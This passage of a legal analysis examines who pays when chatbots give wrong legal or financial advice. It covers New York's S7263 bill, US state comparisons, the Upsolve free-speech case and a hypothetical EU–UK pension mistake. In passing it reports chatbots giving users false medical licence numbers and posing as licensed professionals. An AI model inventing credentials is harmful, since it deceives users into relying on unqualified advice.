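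The word "knowingly" may cause more trouble. The bill treats every operator as knowing that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise a profession, but not as knowing what its chatbot told a particular user. A provider could therefore argue that it did not knowingly permit a single invented bar number, though each complaint it receives weakens that argument. The bill also does not define "impersonate". The attorney general might claim that a chatbot impersonates a lawyer by drafting a motion as one would, but the word ordinarily requires some pretence of being a lawyer.

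The current bill would not help the man in the Bronx, because the chatbot gave him the wrong time limit without posing as a lawyer. If it had posed as one, he could try New York's existing law on deceptive business practices, which lets injured consumers sue for their losses.

### Doctors and architects, but not financial advisers

The bill identifies most of the professions it covers only by article numbers in New York's Education Law. Those articles govern medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, physical therapy, pharmacy, nursing, podiatry, optometry, engineering and land surveying, architecture, psychology, social work and mental health counselling. The bill adds lawyers by citing the Judiciary Law.

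The bill does not cover investment advice, because federal law and other state laws regulate it. More surprisingly, the list omits public accountancy, which New York licenses under the same Education Law. An operator could therefore be in breach if its chatbot falsely claimed to be a tax lawyer and gave a wrong filing date, but not if the chatbot claimed to be a certified public accountant. The false accountant claim might still lead to a case like the one against DoNotPay, since it would mislead customers.

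### Who would be liable for three chatbots

The provider of a general-purpose chatbot is an operator when it runs the chatbot itself. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article by the lawyer Oliver Roberts, gives ChatGPT as an example of technology the bill exempts, but this is right only when another business builds a product on OpenAI's model. OpenAI owns and operates ChatGPT on its own website, so the original text would have made OpenAI liable to the man for his $3,000. Under the current text, OpenAI would risk penalties only if ChatGPT posed as a lawyer.

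If the man had put his question to a court's self-help chatbot, the original text would have treated the court system as the proprietor. The amended definition covers only people and businesses, so probably nobody would be liable if the court had built the chatbot itself. But a company that owned the chatbot and licensed it to the court could be liable for an impersonation, because the exemption protects developers that license technology "to an operator", and the court is no longer an operator. A company that supplied a bank in the same way would not be liable. The drafters probably did not intend this difference.

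A bank that puts a licensed model into its own chatbot is the operator, and the model's developer is exempt. If the man had asked his bank's chatbot about the lawsuit, the bank would have owed him $3,000 under the original text, and it could have recovered the money from the developer only if their contract allowed it. Roberts objects that the law would make the wrong company pay, because the developer often controls the training and the safety features. But the bank chose to offer the chatbot to its customers and, unlike the man, it can negotiate with the developer. If the chatbot recommended an unsuitable fund instead, neither version of the bill would apply, even if the chatbot called itself a financial adviser.

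### Two years without a vote

The Senate's technology committee approved the original text 6–0 in February 2026, according to StateScoop. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill reached the last stage before a Senate vote in both 2025 and 2026, but each June the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee without voting on it, most recently on 5 June 2026. The Assembly's matching bill had reached the same stage on 1 June. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports that lawmakers adjourned in the first week of June.

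S7263 was still in the Rules Committee in LegiScan's record of 2 September, and no later action had appeared by early December. The two-year session runs to the end of the year, so unless lawmakers return and pass the bill before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a different chatbot law on 28 October, which restricts companion chatbots that talk to children. The attorney general will enforce that law too, from 1 January 2027.

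### The sponsor's case and the critics' case

In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) says that a person who impersonates a doctor and makes a patient ill commits a crime. She wants the same standard for chatbots, some of which have given users false medical licence numbers. She says people could still get general information and advice as long as the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional, and professionals could still use AI in their work.

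Gonzalez's description did not match her bill when she wrote it in March 2026, because the bill then banned substantive professional advice whether or not the chatbot claimed a licence. The supporting material also went further than her description. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, quotes its aim that "professional advice is provided only by human professionals". The May amendment brought the bill into line with her description but removed the right to damages that she had defended in the same statement.

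Roberts made the most detailed criticism of the original bill. He argued that it reached far beyond impersonation, because a provider could be liable even if its chatbot openly stated that it was not a lawyer. He expected providers to switch off anything close to legal help, which would hurt people without lawyers most and give lawyers a windfall. He also found the key terms too vague and objected that the bill did not distinguish a consumer chatbot from a tool that a lawyer uses and checks.

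The prediction about refusals is plausible, but the original text gave providers less reason to refuse than Roberts suggests. Users could recover only actual damages, so providers would have owed nothing for correct answers. The bill would have worked more like compulsory insurance against wrong answers than like a ban. Still, wrong answers could have been expensive. One $3,000 award equals twelve and a half years of subscriptions at $20 a month, and a court might find every violation wilful if the provider knew its chatbot answered legal questions. Many providers would probably have blocked questions about users' own cases and kept the general explanations.

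Roberts proposed a law against false claims of a licence or professional review and misleading use of protected titles. The amended bill is close to this, although courts would still have to imagine that the chatbot is a person. It also still requires the AI notice to be at least as large as the largest text on the website. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), a committee called that rule impractical. The committee supported the bill but wanted lawmakers to proceed one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at risk.

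### Laws limited to health care

Dechert contrasts New York's bill, which covers many professions, with narrower laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee. The bar committee cites Nevada, Illinois and Utah as states that began with mental health.

These laws cover a narrower subject, but their prohibitions are not always narrower. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, much like New York's original ban applied to one profession. Nevada prohibits AI systems programmed to provide mental health care, as well as claims that an AI system can provide it. Utah mainly requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits their use of personal data. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is closer to New York's amended text because it prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is providing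 the care.

None of them would help the man in the Bronx. The argument for treating therapy differently is that a bad answer can contribute to a suicide, while most legal mistakes cost money. But someone who misses a legal defence can lose their home, and legal advice is no easier than therapy for a layperson to check.

### Texas makes the disclaimer a condition

In 1999, a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that offered more than a hundred legal forms. A committee of the Texas Supreme Court had sued the seller, Parsons Technology. The judge thought the program went beyond a book of forms because it suggested suitable documents and tailored them to users' answers, which made users more likely to rely on them.

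The legislature responded with a broad exemption. Under the amended Texas Government Code, practising law does not include creating, selling or displaying software, books or forms, even on a website, if they "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

A chatbot is software, so its provider has a good argument that the exemption applies. A notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would probably not be enough, because it does not mention lawyers, and a warning deep in the terms of use is hardly conspicuous. An opponent could reply that the exemption covers products, and that a chatbot discussing a user's lawsuit provides a service. No Texas court seems to have decided the question for generative AI.

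The same disclaimer that makes the software lawful in Texas would not protect a New York operator whose chatbot posed as a lawyer. The Texas exemption still allows negligence claims, but the required disclaimer makes them harder to win, so a Texan who lost the same $3,000 would probably not recover it.

### Utah's sandbox and certified tools

In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, which lets approved companies do things the ordinary rules forbid while a regulator watches the results. These companies may have nonlawyer owners and may use nonlawyers or software to give legal advice. One of them, Rasa Legal, helps people clear their criminal records.

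The companies report on their services and complaints. The regulator looks for three kinds of harm: a wrong legal result, a right lost through ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of an unnecessary service. The man's unused defence would be an example of the second. The court originally planned to run the sandbox for two years and later extended it to seven. Washington State's highest court approved a similar pilot in December 2024.

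A customer who lost money using an approved service would still need a claim in contract or negligence to get compensation, but the regulator's records might show that other customers had complained of the same mistake, which would help to prove carelessness. This approval system suits a company that handles one type of case and learns the outcomes. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot rarely finds out whether a user won or lost, so it could not report the most useful figures.

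Current proposals for AI legal tools divide in a similar way. In Germany, the industry wants an exemption, while consumer groups want a special licence. In the United States, Kahana proposes outside review before release, which would be a type of certification. Certifying a chatbot is harder than certifying a form, because the provider may replace the model within months and the reviewer would have to start again.

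North Carolina has had a stricter exemption since 2016. Websites that turn customers' answers into legal documents may operate if a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed every template. The website must also state that its forms do not replace a lawyer's advice, and it may not disclaim liability or limit the damages a customer can recover. A general-purpose chatbot could not meet the first condition, since it composes its answers without templates. The last condition would be easy to extend to chatbots, and it would stop a provider from combining an exemption with a $240 liability cap. Users would still need a legal ground for their claim, and providers would raise prices or refuse some questions. If one answer in a thousand cost a user $3,000, full compensation would average $3 per answer, which is far less than a lawyer charges but too much for a free service.

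### Upsolve and the right to give advice

A court could also relax the rules by holding that they violate free speech. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to train volunteers to help people complete the same one-page form that the man in the Bronx got wrong. The volunteers, including John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, would ask set questions and explain which boxes to tick. Between 70 and 90 per cent of people sued over debts in New York never respond, so they lose automatically. Everyone in the case agrees that the volunteers would be practising law without a licence.

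In 2022 a federal judge stopped New York from enforcing its licensing law against the programme. The Second Circuit cancelled that order in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). It accepted that the law restricts speech, because it applies only when a volunteer communicates the advice, but found the law content-neutral, because it treats advice to creditors and debtors alike. New York therefore had to satisfy only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

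In *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, Judge Lewis Kaplan (2026) held on 5 March that the law survives intermediate scrutiny. Upsolve may publish its whole training guide, including instructions on when to tick each box, but may not advise individuals about their own cases. Kaplan accepted that less restrictive rules might work, but intermediate scrutiny leaves that choice to the legislature. On 30 March the Supreme Court refused to review the appeals court's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026).

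Upsolve has appealed the dismissal. Berry and Greenberg (2026), in *Upsolve v. James*, a summary of the Cato Institute's brief, argue that a law that allows advice on managing a debt but forbids advice on its legal effect plainly depends on content. Shapiro and Burrus, in *Amicus Brief*, consider the main question to be whether the state must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone. The argument about evidence is more promising for Upsolve, because the same appeals court has already rejected the argument about content. No ruling on the new appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

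The case does not involve AI, but Upsolve's lawyer Betsy Sanz pointed out that New Yorkers already get such advice from "bartenders, barbers, and even chatbots" (Wimer, 2026). The comparison is awkward for New York because the state defends its right to stop a trained pastor from explaining the three-year limit, while a chatbot can give the wrong limit to anyone who asks.

If Kaplan's reasoning survives, New York could probably restrict individual legal advice from chatbots too. But Kaplan stressed that anyone can give such advice after earning a licence. A chatbot cannot earn one, so a rule like the original S7263 would be much closer to a complete ban. Courts have also not settled whether chatbot output is protected speech; in *Garcia*, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold that it was at that early stage. The amended bill is much safer, because the First Amendment gives little protection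 to a business that falsely claims a professional licence.

A victory for Upsolve would improve access to legal advice without making anyone liable for mistakes. Its clients must sign an agreement that neither the volunteer nor the programme accepts liability for the outcome of the case. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* notes that advocates for poorer consumers took opposite sides. Both positions are understandable, since people can lose a case because a volunteer gave them a wrong answer or because they had no one to ask.

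The table applies each model to a wrong answer about the $3,000 debt.

| Model | Who would pay the $3,000 | Who might lose access to help |
|---|---|---|
| S7263 as introduced | The provider, or the business that deployed the chatbot | People without lawyers, if chatbots refuse questions about their own cases |
| S7263 as amended | The user; if the chatbot posed as a lawyer, he may have a claim under other consumer law | Very few people |
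| Texas exemption | The user, unless he can prove negligence despite the warning | Nobody |
| North Carolina's conditions, extended to chatbots | The provider, if the user has a legal ground for his claim | Users of free chatbots, if providers withdraw or charge more |
| Utah's sandbox | The approved company, if the user can prove a breach of contract or negligence | People whose problem no approved company handles |
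| A free-speech win for Upsolve | The client, if a volunteer made the mistake | Nobody; debtors would regain the volunteers' help |

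## One user, several countries: which court, which law and which regulator

When a chatbot's user, its provider and the rule it gets wrong belong to different countries, each country's law may cover only part of the problem. In a hypothetical case, Katrin lives in Munich and has a British pension worth €60,000 from an old job in Bristol. She pays for an American company's chatbot, and in 2026 she asks it whether to move the pension to a scheme in Malta. It recommends the transfer and tells her she will pay no tax because Germany and Malta are both in the EU.

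British law exempted such transfers until 30 October 2024. The British scheme therefore deducts a 25 per cent charge of €15,000 and pays it to the tax authority. Katrin would have left the pension in Britain if she had known about the charge. Her AI provider is also invented, but it has OpenAI's corporate structure and terms.

### The contracting company

Katrin's contract is with the provider's Irish subsidiary, as it would be under OpenAI's European terms, although she thinks of the chatbot as American. OpenAI's *Terms of Use updates* dates that arrangement to 15 February 2024. The American company served most users in the rest of the world, according to OpenAI's *Law Enforcement Policy* (2024).

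The EU's special court rules for consumers work only against the other party to the contract, so Katrin can use them against the Irish company she contracts with but not against its American parent, which built the model. In *Club La Costa and Others* (2023), a Spanish timeshare dispute, a British man had bought a timeshare from one company and also sued several others in the same group. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that belonging to the group did not make those companies parties to his contract.

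### The court

Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012*, usually called Brussels I recast, lets a consumer sue a company in her local courts, while the company can sue her only in her own country. Under Article 19, standard terms normally cannot take away the consumer's right to sue locally. An agreement on a different court is valid if the parties make it after the dispute has arisen, or if it gives the consumer more courts to choose from.

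Article 17 sets two conditions. First, Katrin must have made the contract for a purpose outside her trade or profession. In *Gruber* (2005), which concerned an Austrian farmer who bought tiles for a farmhouse that was partly his home, the CJEU held that a buyer with mixed purposes is a consumer only if the business purpose is negligible. A freelance translator who subscribed for her work and then asked one question about her pension might therefore have to sue in Ireland.

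Second, the provider must do business in Germany or direct its activities there. The CJEU explained this test in *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof* (2010). The business must have shown, before the contract, that it was prepared to deal with consumers in the country, and a website that people there can open is not enough. Evidence can include booking in a foreign language or currency, a telephone number with an international code, or paid search advertising. A provider that sells subscriptions in German and in euros, under terms written for European residents, should meet the test easily.

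The European Commission has nevertheless found that the consumer rules raise more questions in practice than most other rules. Conventus Law's *EU Commission's report released* says the Commission wants clearer definitions of "consumer" and "directed" activity.

Katrin can add a negligence claim against the Irish company in the same Munich court. In *Reliantco* (2020), the CJEU applied the consumer rules to a non-contractual claim that was inseparable from the consumer's contract.

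The American parent is harder to sue in Munich. Brussels I recast mostly leaves jurisdiction over defendants from outside the EU to each country's own rules, and Linklaters' *EU Commission's report released* notes that the Commission considers this insufficient. Under the German rules, Katrin would have to show, for example, that the parent committed a wrong in Germany or has assets there.

### The law of the contract

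A Munich court uses the EU's Rome I Regulation to decide which country's law applies, and it may not be German law. Article 6 applies the law of the country where the consumer lives, on much the same conditions as the rules on which court can hear her case. The parties may choose another law, but she keeps the protections that her home country's law makes compulsory.

In *VKI v Amazon* (2016), an Austrian consumer association objected to terms that applied Luxembourg law to customers in Austria. The CJEU held that such a clause is unfair if it gives consumers the impression that only Luxembourg law applies, without telling them that they keep the compulsory protection of their own law. Katrin does not need this ruling, because the provider's terms choose the law of the user's home, but she would need it if they said only "Irish law applies".

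German law helps her because, if she proves that the service fell below the contractual standard, the Irish company must disprove fault. The exemption had ended well over a year before she asked, so a chatbot that looked up the current rule would have answered correctly. The company could reply that the British transfer paperwork deals with the charge and that she should have read it.

### Where the money was lost

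Katrin needs a non-contractual claim mainly against companies she has no contract with. If a French developer had built the chatbot's model, Brussels I recast would let her sue it in the place "where the harmful event occurred", which can mean the place where the damage arose. Unlike a physical injury, a purely financial loss often has no obvious location.

The CJEU has given different answers on similar facts. In *Kolassa* (2015), an Austrian investor could sue Barclays in Austria over misleading information about its certificates, partly because he had lost the money from an Austrian account. In *VEB v BP*, a Dutch association sued over BP's statements about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The association argued that the investors' losses had occurred in their Dutch accounts, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 12 May 2021* (2021). The blog Conflict of Laws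 explains that this was not enough to give Dutch courts jurisdiction, because BP had no statutory duty to report to investors in the Netherlands.

Katrin's position looks worse than the Dutch investors'. The British scheme took the €15,000 out of a British pension before any money reached Malta, and none of it was ever in Munich. In *Kronhofer* (2004), an Austrian had sent money to Germany and lost it on options traded in London. The CJEU held that he could not sue in Austria merely because he lived and kept most of his assets there. Katrin would probably have to sue the French developer in France.

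The Rome II Regulation generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs to such a claim. Van Calster (2021) points out in *Effectenbezitters* that the regulation has no special rule for pure economic loss. The CJEU has not always insisted that the applicable law be that of the country whose courts have jurisdiction. The European Commission's *Application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) lists the location of financial losses among the open questions.

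For the claim against the Irish company, a court can avoid the problem by applying the law that governs the contract, because Rome II allows an exception where a case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. For the claim against the American parent or the French developer, English law would most likely apply. Katrin would then need to show that a company she had never dealt with had taken responsibility for the chatbot's answer.

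A recent gambling case could have helped the user if she had asked a different question. An Austrian lost nearly €20,000 in an online casino run by a Maltese company without an Austrian licence, and sued two of the company's directors. According to the CJEU's *Online games of chance* (2026), the damage occurred in Austria, where the player lived. *CJEU* (2026), a commentary from the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), explains that the Court treated the breach of the Austrian ban, and not just the lost money, as the harm. Van Calster objects in a comment there that this makes too much depend on how a claimant words the claim.

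If Katrin had asked about her Munich lease, she could likewise have argued that the provider broke Germany's licensing law for legal advice and harmed her in Germany. That argument depends on whether the German law applies to the answer.

### A British question that no licensing rule clearly covers

Under section 1(2) of the German Legal Services Act (RDG), the Act applies to a legal service provided entirely from another country only if the service concerns German law. Katrin's question concerned a British charge, so the Act does not cover the answer, even though she asked in Munich. A consultant in Munich who answered such questions professionally would normally have to register. FIM-Portal's *Als Rechtsdienstleister in einem ausländischen Recht registrieren lassen* is the official guide to doing so.

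A question about her lease would concern German law, but the Irish company could still argue that it only has to follow Irish rules, because EU law generally lets an online business follow the rules of its home country. The Bundestag's research service noted in 2019 that lawyers disagree about whether this exempts online services from other EU countries from the RDG's licensing rule. A company that runs part of the service from Germany has a weaker case. In a ruling published in the case collection IPRspr, a German court applied the licensing rule in the RDG's predecessor to a business that started some of its work in the Netherlands.

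The answer probably falls outside British financial law too, but for a different reason. That law bans unauthorised regulated activities "in the United Kingdom", and advice usually counts as given where the client receives it. Katrin received the answer in Munich, from companies in Ireland and the United States. The FCA therefore probably has no power over the conversation, even though the pension, the tax and the regulator that knows most about such transfers are all British.

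The EU's MiFID II covers advice on financial instruments, which do not include rights in a pension scheme. If the chatbot had also told Katrin to buy a named fund through the Maltese scheme, the Irish company might have needed a licence from the Irish central bank. If the American parent had given that advice, it could try to use an exception for firms outside the EU whose clients approach them entirely on their own initiative. Although Katrin typed the question, the exception does not protect a firm that has solicited customers in the EU, so a provider that advertises subscriptions there would struggle to rely on it.

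Therefore, no licensing authority in these countries clearly has the power to act on the answer about Malta. Consumer authorities in Germany and Ireland could have acted if the provider had advertised its chatbot as a reliable pension adviser, but it did not.

### When a breach of licensing law pays nothing

Even a regulator with clear authority might not be able to get Katrin's money back. Suppose she had lived in London and a court had found that the provider gave unauthorised investment advice. Under section 26 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, she could refuse to be bound by her contract with the provider and recover her subscription fees, plus compensation for having parted with them. Section 26 would not cover the €15,000, because that money left her pension under a separate arrangement with the pension scheme.

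EU law mostly lets each country decide what customers can claim when a firm breaches financial regulation. In *Genil 48* (2013), a case about banks that had not properly assessed their customers, the CJEU held that national law decides the contractual consequences of breaching the earlier version of MiFID. German courts have treated the licensing requirement for banks and investment firms as a law that protects customers, so breaching it can support a claim for the whole loss. For the same unlicensed advice, a Londoner could recover £20 and a Berliner €15,000.

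### The same user in London, Chicago and Toronto

If Katrin moves to London before she asks her question, she contracts with the American company. British law still lets consumers sue a foreign business in their home courts if it directs its activities to the United Kingdom, and the terms specify English law and the local courts. She would have to prove that the provider failed to use reasonable care. Her loss of about £13,000 exceeds the £10,000 limit for small claims, so the loser would normally pay part of the winner's legal fees.

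She would now receive the advice in Britain, but the FCA might still lack authority. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its rules. British law also has an exclusion for overseas advisers with no permanent place of business for such work in the country. It applies when the customer approaches the adviser first or when the advice follows lawful marketing.

If the user is in Chicago, the American terms apply. She has a convenient forum but can recover almost none of her loss, because liability is capped at about $240 on a $20 monthly subscription.

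Toronto represents the countries whose residents contract directly with the American company. This example assumes that the company's general terms are the same there as in the United States. Ontario's consumer law overrides an arbitration clause that would keep a consumer out of court, and in *Douez v Facebook* (2017) the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a clause that required a Canadian user's privacy claim to be heard in California. Katrin could probably sue in Ontario's Small Claims Court, which hears cases worth up to C$50,000, but it is less certain that the court would also set aside the liability cap. In a country without such protection, she would have the same $240 claim as in Chicago and might have to bring it from another continent.

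| Home | Company | Court | Contract law | Ombudsman | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Irish subsidiary | Munich Regional Court | German | None that can bind the provider | Up to €15,000, less her share of the blame, if the service fell below the required standard |
| London | American company | County Court | English | None, because the provider is not an authorised firm | Up to her full loss, if she proves carelessness |
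| Chicago | American company | Arbitration or small claims court | Californian | None | About $240, unless she proves something much worse than ordinary negligence |
| Toronto | American company | Small Claims Court, if it rejects the arbitration clause | Californian, subject to Ontario's consumer law | None, because the provider is not a registered investment firm | Anything from $240 to her full loss, if she proves her claim |

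OpenAI's European terms also direct users to the EU's Online Dispute Resolution platform, which helped consumers find a body to settle a complaint. The EU closed the platform on 20 July 2025, but the terms still linked to it in September 2026. Katrin can ask the European Consumer Centre in Germany to contact the Irish company for her, but the centre cannot order it to pay.

### Collecting the money

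If Katrin wins in Munich, the Irish subsidiary makes her judgment easier to enforce. Courts and enforcement officers in one EU country must generally give effect to a judgment from another without a new approval procedure, so she could use hers against the company's Irish bank account.

A judgment against the American company cannot be enforced in the United States in the same way. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to recognise many of each other's civil judgments, and it has applied between the EU and the United Kingdom since 1 July 2025. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it. Katrin would have to ask an American state court to recognise her judgment under that state's law. California, for example, generally recognises final foreign money judgments if the foreign court had jurisdiction and its procedure was fair.

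The Convention could still help if she won in London and the American company had assets in the EU, but the wording of her claim would matter again. For claims outside contract, the Convention's main ground for recognition covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, not pure economic loss. A judgment on the contract would be safer, because the terms let her sue in her local courts and the Convention allows recognition of a judgment from a court the parties agreed on.

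### Why she might not sue

The consumer rules exist partly because cross-border claims are usually small. *Consumer Contracts (PIL)* (Rösler, 2012) notes that consumers would be less likely to enforce such claims without these rules. Access to a local court spares consumers the cost of litigating abroad, but they still face the cost of a lawsuit at home.

In Germany the loser pays both sides' costs at statutory rates. For a €15,000 claim these come to roughly €5,500 in the first court, where Katrin must have a lawyer. If the court also needs a €5,000 expert report on how the chatbot searched for tax rules, she risks €10,500 to win €15,000, and suing makes financial sense only if her chance of success is above about 41 per cent. If her loss were €1,500 and the court needed the same report, she would risk about €6,000 and need a chance of about 80 per cent. Legal expenses insurance, which many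 Germans have, would change the calculation.

The EU has a cheaper written procedure that consumers can use without a lawyer for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. Katrin's claim is too large for it. The €1,500 claim would qualify, but a procedure built around standard forms is poorly suited to a dispute over how a provider tested its chatbot. A person with that loss therefore has no practical way to pursue it, even though a court has jurisdiction and the applicable law is favourable.

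### One action for many users

Directive (EU) 2020/1828 lets approved consumer associations sue on behalf of many consumers at once. They can ask for an order to stop a practice and for redress, such as compensation or refunds. The Directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, including those on unfair terms, misleading practices, digital services and investment services. It does not cover ordinary negligence or national licensing laws such as Germany's Legal Services Act (RDG).

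Germany went further in 2023 and opened its new collective action to consumers' civil claims in general. The association must show that the case may affect at least 50 consumers, and consumers must register to benefit. For redress, their claims must be essentially similar. Claims for refunds of subscription fees after a false advertisement fit this requirement well, but claims for losses from advice fit it poorly because each user asked a different question, had different reasons to trust the answer and lost a different sum.

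A model declaratory action, which the same German law allows, would suit Katrin better. In this procedure the court decides only the shared questions. If the chatbot had given 200 people the same outdated rule on British pensions, an association could ask for a ruling that the service fell below the required standard. The court would hear the expensive technical evidence only once, and Katrin would then have to prove only what was particular to her, such as her reliance on the answer and her loss.

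An association cannot simply use Katrin's right to sue at home, because it is not a consumer. In December 2025, however, the CJEU let Dutch foundations sue Apple's Irish company in the Netherlands over App Store prices on behalf of everyone who had bought apps in the Dutch store. That case concerned competition law, and the Court relied on the fact that the store targeted the Dutch market. A German association could make a similar argument about a chatbot sold to Germans, but the pension losses occurred in Britain, which would be an obstacle.

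Users have less scope to sue as a group in London. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a damages claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users, because a court would have had to assess each person's loss. For users in Chicago, the provider's terms of service ban class actions.

A German association also has to find the 50 consumers before it can sue. Katrin can see only her own conversation. The provider has the records of the other conversations, but it has no general duty to tell users that it gave them the wrong rule.
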